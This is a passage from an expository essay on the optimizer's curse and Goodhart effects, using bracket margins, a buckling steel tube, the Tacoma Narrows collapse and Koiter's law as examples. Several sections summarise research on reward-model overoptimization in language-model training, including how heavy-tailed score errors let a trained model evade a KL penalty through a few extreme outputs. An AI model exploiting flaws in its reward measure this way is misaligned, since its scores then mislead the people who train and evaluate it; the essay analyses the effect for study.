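The same argument applies to safety margins. Suppose an engineer compares a thousand designs for a bracket, all of which have a true margin of 10 per cent, meaning that each can carry 110 per cent of its greatest load. The engineer doesn't know this. A calculation estimates each margin with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The best of the thousand will appear to have a margin of about

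10 + 5 × 3.24 = 26 per cent

The selection has done no harm so far, because the chosen bracket is as strong as any of the others. Gelman says of the curse in general that the decision may be perfectly good and only the forecast of its outcome too optimistic. *Valuing Winners* draws the same distinction using *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best available one. Regret depends on which option someone picks, not on what they believed about it, so picking the highest estimate can work well.

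In engineering, however, the estimate usually guides the next decision too. If the specification asks for a margin of 10 per cent, a bracket with an apparent margin of 26 per cent seems to contain unnecessary metal. The engineer removes material until the apparent margin has fallen 16 points to 10 per cent. The true margin falls by the same amount, from 10 to about −6 per cent, and the bracket can no longer carry its greatest load.

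This calculation assumes that the error stays the same, in percentage points, as the metal comes off. If the error shrinks in proportion to the bracket's strength, the true margin ends at about −4 per cent. Either way, the selection causes the failure, not the trimming. If the engineer had calculated the margin of a single design and adjusted it to an apparent 10 per cent, the true margin would be negative only if the error exceeded 10 points, or two standard deviations, which has about a 2 per cent chance of happening. With a thousand candidates, at least one error is practically certain to be that large, and the engineer ends up choosing the design with the largest error.

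| Designs compared | Average apparent margin of the best | Average true margin after trimming | Chance that the true margin is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 100 | 22.5% | −2.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 26.2% | −6.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.3% | −14.3% | over 99.9% |

Thirty designs are enough to make the odds even.

An optimizer normally selects and trims in one step, by searching for the lightest design with an apparent margin of at least 10 per cent, but the result is the same. Any of the thousand brackets can lose metal until its apparent margin is 10 per cent, and the one with the most favourable error can lose the most, so it ends up the lightest. The report on the finished bracket shows the specified margin of 10 per cent, so nobody sees the suspicious 26 per cent.

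A real search has fewer independent errors than candidates, because similar designs tend to share errors. If the errors of every pair of the thousand brackets had a correlation of 0.75, the best bracket would appear to have a margin of about 18 per cent, and trimming would leave a true margin of about 2 per cent on average. The shared error could still shift that margin several percentage points either way, so roughly one trimmed bracket in three would be too weak. This is much better than near-certain failure but far worse than the 2 per cent risk for a single design.

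### Regressional Goodhart and the shrinking of estimates

The brackets were all equally strong, so their estimated margins differed only because of error. Usually the candidates do differ in strength, and a high estimate then reflects both real strength and favorable error. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it occurs with any inexact measure. In their simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. When the measure is the estimated margin and the goal is the true margin, the effect is the same as the optimizer's curse.

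When both the goal and the noise are normal and independent of each other, it is possible to work out how much of a high score is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. Let m be the average true value across all candidates, τ the standard deviation of the true values, σ the standard deviation of the errors and e the average error, which is zero for unbiased estimates. A candidate with the estimate x then has an expected true value of

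m + (x − m − e) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. An estimate above the average should keep only that share of its lead, a correction statisticians call *shrinkage*. If the errors are tiny, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. If the candidates are all alike, the fraction is zero and every estimate shrinks to the average, as it should for the thousand brackets.

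If the true margins of the thousand brackets also vary, with an average of 10 per cent and the same standard deviation as the errors, 5 points, the estimates spread more widely. Their standard deviation is about 7.1 points, and the best bracket appears to have a margin of 33 per cent. The fraction is one half, so its expected true margin is 21.5 per cent. That is about twice the average, but 11.5 points less than the estimate. Trimming the bracket to an apparent 10 per cent still leaves a true margin of about −1.5 per cent. If the engineer had a better calculation, with errors of 2 points instead of 5, the overstatement would be only 2.4 points and the trimmed bracket would keep a margin of 7.6 per cent.

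In this model, stronger selection always improves the expected true value, but by less than it raises the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the normal case "benign" for this reason. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the surviving candidates falls towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. For the brackets with varied margins, the correlation between estimated and true margin is 0.71 across all designs and about 0.25 among those that would rank in the top thousandth. The leading designs as a group are much better than average, but their order within the group is mostly luck. The correlation falls slowly when the estimates are good. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the errors are a fifth as large as the real differences, the measure remains a useful guide until selection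 is stricter than about one in 270,000.

The *Benign* paper also allows the error to depend on the goal. If better designs tend to have errors that raise their scores more, then error makes up more of a high score and the expected true value for a given score is lower, at least when the goal varies more than the error.

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers from a language model a person would prefer. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true values and trained smaller reward models on labels it produced. When they picked answers by the smaller models' scores, the large model's score first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Independent normal errors can't produce that fall, so they concluded that either the errors had some other distribution (possibly a heavy-tailed one, in which errors are occasionally enormous)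 or another kind of Goodhart effect was responsible.

### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with "disciplined skepticism." Before looking at them, the decision maker writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values. A second distribution describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines both distributions with the estimates to give a revised, or *posterior*, distribution, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest posterior average. When both distributions are normal, this average is the shrunken estimate.

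The remedy works because the posterior average takes all the estimates into account. Given those estimates, the expected difference between an option's true value and its posterior average is zero. The choice depends only on the estimates, so the expected difference is zero for the chosen option too. Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls the solution "rather straightforward". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, similarly suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, if one can trust the probability distribution.

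Shrinkage does not always change the decision. If all the estimates are equally precise and the options share one prior, every estimate moves towards the same average by the same fraction, so their order stays the same. Kuraś and colleagues saw this in simulations, where giving the teams a prior that matched the real spread of prototypes reduced the average overestimate from 0.058 to 0.014, on a scale where the best prototype scored 0.763, but did not improve the prototypes they finally chose. Correcting the estimate is still useful for a bracket, because it stops the engineer from removing the wrong amount of metal.

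When some estimates are more precise than others, the correction can change which design ranks first. Suppose that past brackets had an average margin of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. A rough calculation, with errors of 10 points, puts the margin of an unusual new bracket at 26 per cent. A thorough one, with errors of 2 points, puts that of a familiar bracket at 20 per cent. The formula reduces the new bracket's margin to 13 per cent and the familiar one's only to 19, so the familiar bracket is the better choice. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same correction to the automatic improvement of instructions for language models. In each cycle the method keeps the variant with the largest measured gain and reuses that measurement as the estimate of the gain. The measured gains, chained together, came to 29.4 per cent, which the paper treats as inflated because each cycle added its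 own lucky error.

Testing the winner again also helps, and requires no prior. The new measurement played no part in the selection, so its error has no tendency to be favourable. Kuraś and colleagues gave teams five tests per round and varied how many went to new prototypes. Using all five on new prototypes was the worst policy in 23 of 24 settings, and the best policies used two to four of the five to re-test the leaders. The second test's error must be independent of the first's, however, and repeating the same stress calculation on the same bracket only reproduces the original error.

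### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim raises the obvious difficulty with the Bayesian solution, which requires a probability distribution for the true values and another for the errors: "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function, the curve that describes such a distribution.)

An engineer with a large batch of candidates can estimate the prior partly from the batch itself. The estimates for the thousand equal brackets average about 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. An engineer who knows that the calculation's errors alone have a standard deviation of 5 points can infer that the brackets hardly differ and that the apparent 26 per cent is luck. *SAGE* uses this approach, which is called *empirical Bayes*. It still requires the engineer to know the size of the errors. Someone who believed that the errors had a standard deviation of only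 1 point would conclude from the same data that the brackets really varied, and would keep almost all of the 26 per cent.

A prior that is too broad barely corrects the estimate. If the engineer assumes that true margins vary with a standard deviation of 50 points, the estimate shrinks only from 26.2 to 26.0 per cent. The mathematical guarantee still holds, as it does for any prior, because it concerns the average outcome when true margins follow that prior. It does not establish that the margins of actual brackets do. Selection seems to make the results especially sensitive to the choice of prior, and Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to reduce this problem by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

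*The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal's blog essay on choosing between charities, quotes an argument that rough estimates of a donation's value always need to be adjusted using a prior, but that an explicit calculation can rarely supply the adjustment. The designers of the Conway and Menai bridges arguably adjusted informally in this way when they raised their safety factor for an untried design.

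The objection is strongest for unusual designs. A prior based on ordinary brackets describes the next ordinary bracket well, but a strong search tends to return a design outside that population, and the error distribution may not apply to it either. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) warns that learned models' predictions for wings can become unreliable on the unusual designs that optimization favours.

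The shrinkage formula shows what such a change can do. Suppose the apparent margin is 26 per cent, the average true margin is 10 per cent, and the true margins and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average error e is zero, the expected true margin is 18 per cent. But if the winner has very thin walls, and the calculation overstates the margins of thin-walled brackets by 12 points on average, then e is 12 and the expected true margin is only 12 per cent. An engineer who applied the ordinary correction would expect 18, remove enough metal to lower the margin by 8 points to the specified 10, and be left with an expected 4. To do better, the engineer would have to know the average error for thin-walled brackets, which can't be learned from the records of ordinary brackets if nobody has built and tested any thin-walled ones.

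## How strong optimization moves a design into conditions its model omits

The calculation for thin-walled brackets was off by 12 percentage points on average. The error can be much larger for a steel tube, where a formula can be exactly right over a wide range and then wrong by a factor of sixteen outside it.

### A tube with 4 square centimetres of metal

Suppose a steel tube 12 metres long stands upright, hinged at both ends, and carries a load on top. Its cross-section contains 4 square centimetres of metal, so it weighs about 38 kilograms. The engineer can choose only the radius r. The wall thickness t is the metal area A divided by the circumference, 2πr, so a wider tube has a thinner wall.

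Under too much load, a long tube bows out sideways as a whole. Engineers call this Euler buckling, and it is also what the hanging bar would have done if something had pushed it from below. For a thin-walled tube of length L, the load that causes it is

overall buckling load = π²EAr² / (2L²)

where E is the stiffness of steel, about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre. This load grows as the square of the radius, so a tube twice as wide can carry four times as much before it bows.

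The wall can also buckle locally, wrinkling like an empty drinks can under someone's foot. By the classical formula, a perfect thin cylinder does this at a stress of 0.605Et/r. Multiplying by the metal area, and replacing t with A/(2πr), gives

wall buckling load = 0.605EA² / (2πr²)

which falls as the square of the radius. The tube's real strength is the lower of the two loads.

| Radius | Wall thickness | Overall buckling load | Wall buckling load | Real strength |
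|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 1.27 mm | 6.9 kN | 1,232 kN | 6.9 kN |
| 10 cm | 0.64 mm | 27 kN | 308 kN | 27 kN |
| 15 cm | 0.42 mm | 62 kN | 137 kN | 62 kN |
| 18.3 cm | 0.35 mm | 92 kN | 92 kN | 92 kN |
| 25 cm | 0.25 mm | 171 kN | 49 kN | 49 kN |
| 36.6 cm | 0.17 mm | 368 kN | 23 kN | 23 kN |

The strongest tube has a radius of about 18 centimetres and carries 92 kilonewtons. Suppose the engineer's model contains only the first formula, and there is room for a tube of twice that radius. The predicted strength rises with the radius, so an optimizer will choose the widest tube that fits. The model predicts that this tube will carry 368 kilonewtons, but the tube's wall fails at 23 kilonewtons.

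The model also ignores yielding. If this tube were made of the same steel as the hanging bar, it would yield at 100 kilonewtons, so carrying the predicted 368 would require a much stronger steel. Adding a yield limit would lower the prediction without making the design safe. The model would then predict 100 kilonewtons for every tube wider than about 19 centimetres, including the widest, which would still fail at 23 kilonewtons.

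### Too simple a model, or a different regime

This is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In *model insufficiency*, the measure is a simplification that works well near the cases people used to build it, and its error grows with distance from them. For instance, a rule for beams might ignore the beam's own weight. If that weight adds 2 per cent to the bending caused by a fixed load on a 5-metre span, it adds 20 per cent on a 50-metre span with the same cross-section. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case in which someone fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are small in the observed range. Selection then moves towards the region where those terms are large.

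In a *change in regime*, the measure may be entirely correct in the ordinary range, but a different process takes over beyond some boundary. Writing M for the measure, G for the goal and a for the boundary, their simple model is:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

One of their examples is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the layer of air that the ground slows down. The steel tube has a harsher version of the same structure. If M is the predicted strength and G the real strength, both in kilonewtons, then:

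G = M, where M ≤ 92

G = 92² / M, where M > 92

Above the boundary, every increase in the score is a loss of strength.

The two kinds differ in what tests on ordinary designs can reveal. An engineer who measured 5-metre beams carefully could detect the missing 2 per cent and work out how it grows. Tests of narrow tubes would show no error, because their walls never buckle first. The line between the two kinds isn't perfectly sharp, since the full equations for a curved sheet of steel cover both sorts of buckling, and the column formula could be called a simplified version of them. But knowing this helps little if an engineer has only the column formula and a file of successful tests.

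### Why weak optimization gives no warning

The optimizer's curse appears as soon as someone compares two options and grows slowly after that, so a small trial gives a fair idea of what a large search will do. A small trial of the tube gives no such indication, because an engineer who tries radii up to 15 centimetres, or even 18, gets exactly the predicted strength.

As the radius grows, the ratio of the wall buckling load to the overall buckling load, which the model doesn't calculate, falls in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the radius. The ratio is 180 at a radius of 5 centimetres, 11 at 10 and 2.2 at 15. It is 1 for the best tube, and doubling that tube's radius would reduce it to a sixteenth. At 5 centimetres, leaving wall buckling out of the model is sensible. Engineers leave out many such effects because they make no difference to the designs they are working on.

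Harder optimization also brings real gains at first. If the engineer starts with a tube of radius 9.2 centimetres, which carries 23 kilonewtons, widening it to 18.3 centimetres makes it four times as strong. Widening it to 36.6 centimetres loses the entire gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a general result like this and calls it "Goldilocks' law". However little information a proxy contains about the true objective, some proxy exists that a sufficiently restricted optimizer can use to improve on the present state. With a modest amount of information, a sufficiently capable optimizer would instead cause a catastrophe. The theorem establishes that a safe restriction exists, but not how to find it. For the tube, the limit is 18.3 centimetres, which nobody can calculate without the missing formula.

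The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse would not help here, because the column formula has been accurate for narrow tubes. Loading the chosen tube would reveal the mistake immediately, if the engineer could spare the tube, since the test would crush it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, gives a simulated example in which the break is just as abrupt. A program recommends content to a user and adjusts it according to the user's answers, with a single number setting the size of the adjustments. The measure was the user's satisfaction, calculated on the assumption that past content has little influence on taste. The goal was the user's satisfaction when that influence is stronger. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the number, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting for the goal, 0.31, scored 56,539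 on the goal, while the best setting for the measure, 0.19, scored only 986 on it.

### When the errors have a heavy tail

The tube's error follows from known physics. When nobody knows where the errors lie, it is still possible to ask what kind of errors make strong selection useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. They keep only candidates with a score of at least t and work out what happens to the average true value as t rises. Their theorem has four conditions:

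1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite average.
3. X is *subexponential*: for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
4. The tail of V is sufficiently lighter: tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, as selection for high scores gets stronger, the average of V among the selected candidates approaches its average among all candidates. In the limit, selection does no better than choosing at random, a result Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart".

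The third condition means that a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one very large error, and rarely from two fairly large ones. This is because the chance that at least one of two errors exceeds a high level is about twice the chance for a single error, and under the condition the sum exceeds that level no more often than this. Errors with power-law tails satisfy the condition, as do lognormal errors, whose logarithms are normally distributed, but normal errors do not.

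How much a candidate's true value affects its chance of reaching a high score depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose an ordinary candidate has a true value of 0 and a better one has a true value of 2. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the score to reach is 10, the ordinary candidate needs an error of 10 and the better one needs only 8, which is about 80 million times as likely. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³ and the score to reach is 100, they need errors of 100 and 98, so the better candidate is only 6 per cent more likely to succeed and true value hardly affects which candidates are selected.

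The table below compares these two kinds of error at equal selection strength. True values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Candidates selected | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10 per cent | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Best 1 per cent | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Best 0.1 per cent | 2.5 | 0.3 |
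| Best one in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

Someone who selects the best tenth can't tell from the results which kind of error is at work.

The proof splits the possible true values V into four ranges. Very low values are rare, and would need an even larger error X to reach the threshold. For values around the average, the tail of X is so flat that requiring a high score barely changes their relative frequency. A moderately high V together with a moderately high X is less likely than one enormous X. A V high enough to reach the threshold almost unaided is rarer still, because V has the lighter tail. Only the range around the average therefore contributes much, so the average V given a high score is nearly the same as the average V overall.

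The word "sufficiently" in the fourth condition matters because selection can still raise the true value when the error's tail is only somewhat heavier. Suppose both tails follow power laws, with P(V > t) falling as 1/t³ and P(X > t) as 1/t^2.5. Large errors then outnumber large true values among the selected candidates, but the few excellent candidates are good enough to keep the average true value rising without limit. Under power laws, the error's tail must be heavier by more than one power of t before selection becomes useless.

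Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for light tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors X, and the true value V has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the average true value without limit. This theorem also requires V and X to be independent.

The paper mainly concerns the training of language models, where developers often limit the damage from a faulty score by penalizing departures from the original model's behaviour. They measure the departure by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares how likely each output is before and after training. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty can fail completely. Suppose a trained model gives a total probability of c/t to outputs with scores above t. As t grows, these outputs become rarer and the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the average score still rises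 by about c or more. A system can therefore stay close to ordinary behaviour on average and still get its high score from a few extreme cases. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that dependence between error and true value explains the fall in true scores that Gao and colleagues observed. Gao's team attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

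### When the goal gets worse than average

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same measure, the sum of goal and error, but mostly ask whether it remains correlated with the goal among the top candidates. Most of their theorems assume that the goal and error are independent, and each assumes particular distributions. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the average goal value rises to a plateau as selection tightens, and the correlation becomes exactly zero. They call this weak Goodhart because further selection is useless but harmless.

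With the same bounded goal and a power-law error, the correlation becomes negative. The average goal first rises and then falls sharply, back to where it would have been without selection. This agrees with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Selection can become counterproductive roughly when the selected fraction falls below the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If errors are a fifth as large as the real differences, the threshold is one candidate in five. For normal errors of the same size, it was one in 270,000. The threshold also depends on the goal. In one example where the goal also had a power-law tail and the ratio was 1 in 256, the correlation turned negative only at about one candidate in four million.

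For lognormal errors, they have only computations, not a theorem, and they treat the results with caution. The average value of the goal seemed to rise, fall, and then rise again to a new high. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case because the goal is bounded and lognormal errors are subexponential. Under strong enough selection, the average must therefore return to one half, so the second rise can't last.

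The widest tube has the highest predicted strength, but its actual strength is 23 kilonewtons. A tube with a radius chosen at random between zero and 36.6 centimetres would average 38. The results for independent errors cannot explain why the widest tube does worse than a random one, because here the error depends on the radius, which also determines the strength. The error is zero for narrow tubes and reaches 345 kilonewtons for the widest.

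Dependence between the error and the goal can do much more damage than this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit as selection strengthens, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the shape of the error's tail changes with the goal. The tail is heaviest for the worst candidates, so the highest scores come from them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives another example, in which large errors tend to accompany a low goal and selection drives the goal to its minimum. In this example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

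Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that strong optimization will select good designs either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors that average zero, and all other candidates have no error. Extremely high scores then come from mediocre candidates with lucky errors, and the average true value of the winners approaches zero as selection gets stronger. To rely on one of the reassuring theorems, an engineer would usually have to know which failure modes the model omits.

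### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, a leading authority on suspension bridges, relied on the *deflection theory* of the Austrian engineer Josef Melan. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) explains Melan's insight that the deck and the cables carry vertical loads together. Because a heavily loaded cable is hard to pull out of shape, a long, heavy bridge needs much less help from *stiffening trusses*, the deep lattice girders along the roadway. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, designed by an older method, had trusses 40 feet deep. Moisseiff applied Melan's theory to the Manhattan Bridge, whose trusses were 25 feet deep.

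The state engineer Clark Eldridge first proposed a conventional bridge at Tacoma with trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal Public Works Administration considered this too expensive. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, which saved a lot of steel, and the federal grant and loan for the redesigned bridge came to $6.4 million. The $4.6 million difference reflects the whole redesign, not the girders alone. The depth of Eldridge's trusses would have been about 1/104 of the main span, while the depth of Moisseiff's girders was 1/350. The bridge was also 39 feet wide between its cables, 1/72 of its 2,800-foot main span, making it narrower for its length than any earlier bridge.

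Three engineers reviewed the plans. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening girders, and said they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They treated the wind as a steady sideways push. They thought the only limit on the deck's narrowness was how far it could move sideways without alarming drivers, and that the span could have been even longer. According to the engineering website The Constructor, the design allowed for a wind of 100 miles per hour (161 kilometres per hour). Wind pressure grows as the square of speed, so the 42-mile-per-hour wind measured on the morning of the collapse pressed on the bridge with less than a fifth of the force it could supposedly withstand. According to the Open University's teaching material on the collapse, nobody had tested the deck's aerodynamics in a wind tunnel beforehand.

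The deck had moved up and down in the wind since construction, which earned the bridge the nickname Galloping Gertie. On the last morning it was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock the motion suddenly changed to a twist of 12 cycles a minute, which tilted the roadway up to 45 degrees each way. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) gives 11:02 as the time the first large section of roadway fell.

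The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. A second article in STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reprints the conclusions of their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941). The engineers found that the bridge was well designed and built to resist all the static forces engineers usually considered, including wind. It failed because of excessive oscillations, made possible by its extraordinary flexibility and small capacity to absorb dynamic forces. A slipped clamp on the north cable probably set off the twisting. The tenth conclusion, that criteria for rigidity against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces", could describe a regime change.

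Scholars still disagree about what started the twisting. Many textbooks blamed simple resonance, in which the wind pushes in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. Green and Unruh reject this in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2006), because at 42 miles per hour the deck would shed whirls of air about once a second, while the bridge twisted only once every five seconds. Olson and colleagues report a different explanation, by Billah and Scanlan, in which the wind amplifies the twisting more as wind speed rises. The state transport department calls this *torsional flutter* in its *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, meaning that the twisting deck produces air forces that twist it further. *The role of aerodynamic forces in a mathematical model for suspension bridges* (2014) instead attributes the onset of twisting to the structure itself. Once the vertical motion is large enough, part of its energy suddenly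 passes into twisting, at a threshold that in this model doesn't depend on the air forces. In all of these accounts, the bridge failed through a motion that no static calculation could represent.

### A design without an optimizer

Moisseiff chose a shallow deck because of a budget and, to some extent, because he liked the simple appearance of shallow girders. He did so without a computer search or a comparison of thousands of candidates, but the reasoning resembles the choice of the wide tube. The theory was sound for the loads it covered, and under that theory a shallower deck saved steel with no apparent drawback, because the calculation did not count the loss of resistance to twisting.

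The bridge showed more warning signs than the tube does. Its deck moved visibly for months, and Moisseiff had seen smaller movements on two of his other bridges. But the vertical motion caused no evident structural damage, and Eldridge told a newspaper that it didn't affect the bridge's safety. The twisting that destroyed the deck had not occurred on this bridge before.

The omitted danger was also old. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) lists twisting oscillations at the Brighton Chain Pier, which collapsed in 1836, and the Wheeling Suspension Bridge, which collapsed in 1854. Four months after the Tacoma failure, the engineer J. K. Finch reviewed a century of such accidents and concluded that the profession had forgotten them. This history weakens the case as evidence about strong optimization, because wind destroyed bridges long before anyone could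 refine a design with the deflection theory, and better historical knowledge might have saved the Tacoma bridge. The theory also didn't always lead to disaster. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with practically no stiffening truss, and its great weight kept it steady.

The collapse shows that this mechanism can occur in practice, although a single case, remembered because it failed, can't show how often such savings end badly. Competent engineers, using a correct theory and under pressure to save money, moved the bridge's design into conditions where a different kind of failure became the main danger, and its large safety margin against steady wind did nothing to prevent that failure. Leading bridge engineers who studied Eldridge's original plans told the transport department that his bridge would still be standing. If they are right, the 17 feet of extra depth that the deflection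 theory treated as unnecessary would have prevented the collapse.

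## How optimization makes several failure modes coincide

The Tacoma bridge failed in a mode that its designers had left out of their calculations. Even when the specification includes every mode, a structure can fail below its calculated strength if the calculation treats each mode separately. Optimization makes this more likely because it tends to bring the failure loads of different modes together. The strongest steel tube, for example, was the one whose wall buckled at the same load as the tube as a whole.

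### The lightest structure fails in every mode at once

A *buckling mode* is a shape into which a compressed structure bends or wrinkles, and each mode has its own critical load. According to an old design rule, the lightest structure for a given load reaches all its critical loads together. Suppose a lattice tower has to carry 100 kilonewtons, and one of its bars would buckle only if the tower carried 150. That bar is thicker than it needs to be, so the designer can thin it until it too would buckle at 100. Doing the same for every compressed bar produces a tower in which they all buckle at once. An optimizer that minimizes weight does the same, because spare strength adds weight and the objective doesn't reward it.

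In *Worst shapes of imperfections for space trusses with many simultaneously buckling members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis analysed trusses with as many coincident buckling modes as compressed bars. Optimized plates and shells usually have fewer coincident modes. *Optimized design of the longitudinally loaded and stiffened plate* shows an optimized plate with three simultaneous buckling loads.

Failure modes coincide only where the designer can still save weight by giving up spare capacity in one of them. Hutchinson and He (2000), in *Buckling of cylindrical sandwich shells with metal foam cores*, minimized the weight of a cylinder whose wall is a layer of metal foam between two thin metal sheets. The wall can buckle as a whole, and the sheets can wrinkle or yield. When the foam's density was free to vary, the lightest cylinders for small loads buckled and wrinkled together, those for medium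 loads reached all three limits, and those for large loads buckled and yielded together. But when they fixed the density in advance, the lightest cylinders for small loads reached only the overall buckling limit.

An algorithm can also make failure modes coincide by accident. Programs often combine several of the lowest buckling loads into one smooth function, because the lowest mode can change from one step to the next. Prabha and Kumar (2026), in *Topology optimization with buckling constraints*, show that if the program combines more loads than are critical, higher ones can merge with the lowest. (Topology optimization computes where material should go, including which members should exist.) Their method recalculates at each step how many loads to combine.

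### A pole on two springs

Coincidence would do little harm if the modes did not interact. The Augusti column, a classic model named after the engineer Giuliano Augusti, illustrates a case where they do. A rigid pole stands on a hinge with a weight on top. One spring resists leaning north or south, and another resists leaning east or west. If the designer has a fixed total stiffness to divide between the springs, the pole is strongest when they are equally stiff, because the weaker spring determines the load at which it buckles. At this optimum, the two buckling modes therefore occur at the same load.

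Let λ be the weight divided by the weight at which the upright pole buckles. Let θ be the lean in one compass direction, in radians, so that sin θ is the distance the top has moved that way as a fraction of the pole's length. If the pole leans only to the north, the weight that it can hold in balance is

λ = θ / sin θ ≈ 1 + θ²/6

This rises as the pole leans, so buckling is gradual and the pole gives plenty of warning. If it leans by θ to the north and also by θ to the east, the weight is

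λ ≈ 1 − θ²/3

The pole now gets weaker as it leans, so a weight just heavy enough to start it leaning is more than enough to bring it down. This happens because the system's energy includes a term proportional to the square of the northward lean times the square of the eastward lean. The term is zero unless the pole leans in both directions at once, so an engineer who studies each direction separately will never see it.

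Separating the modes delays the collapse. If one spring is 10 per cent stiffer than the other, the pole leans steadily in the weaker direction until it reaches about 21 degrees, then starts to move in the other direction too. With a difference of 1 per cent, this second movement starts at 7 degrees, and with equal springs it can start immediately. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) describes the same pattern in stiffened plates.

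### Koiter's law

No real pole starts perfectly upright. Suppose the springs at rest hold it at a slight tilt of ε to the north and ε to the east. For small leans, the weight it can balance becomes

λ ≈ 1 − θ²/3 − ε/θ

The last term matters most when the lean is small, and the middle term when it is large. The weight is greatest in between, where θ³ = 3ε/2, and there it equals

λ(max) ≈ 1 − (3ε/2)^(2/3)

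This is an example of *Koiter's law*. W. T. Koiter showed in his 1945 doctoral thesis that when a structure weakens equally whichever way it buckles, a small flaw of size ε reduces its strength by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3). The constant of proportionality measures the structure's *imperfection sensitivity*, or how much strength it loses when its shape departs slightly from the ideal.

The exponent in Koiter's law makes even tiny flaws matter. Making a flaw a thousand times smaller makes the loss of strength only a hundred times smaller, whereas the loss would be a thousand times smaller if it were proportional to the flaw. A tilt of 0.01 radian in each direction (a centimetre per metre) reduces the pole's strength by about 6 per cent, and a tenth of that tilt still reduces it by 1.3 per cent. More careful manufacture therefore helps less than one might expect.

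Some structures weaken when they buckle one way and strengthen when they buckle the other. If a flaw pushes such a structure in the weak direction, the loss of strength is proportional to the square root of the flaw's size, so a small flaw causes a disproportionately large loss. This follows from the load-deflection formula in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2025).

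The constant varies greatly between structures. In *Shell Buckling*, Bushnell explains why thin shells can collapse violently. A thin wall is far stiffer against compression in its own plane than against bending, so it can store a lot of energy while barely changing shape. Buckling converts that energy into bending, which requires large movements. Peek and Triantafyllidis note that flaws can reduce the strength of a compressed cylinder by a factor of five or more.

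Kouhia and colleagues give an example in which the coincident modes are buckling and yielding. Their column is a rigid bar on a single spring at its base, which stands in for the bending stiffness of a square steel column. The spring softens as the steel yields. What they call the naive approach is to calculate the load that crushes the column and the load that buckles it, and make both equal to the load it has to carry. Neglecting the axial force's effect on bending strength, their equation for a column with an initial tilt of θ₀ gives

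fraction of strength lost = S × θ₀^(2/3)

S = (3 / 2^(2/3)) × a^(1/3)

a = ((ξ/η)² − ½) / 3

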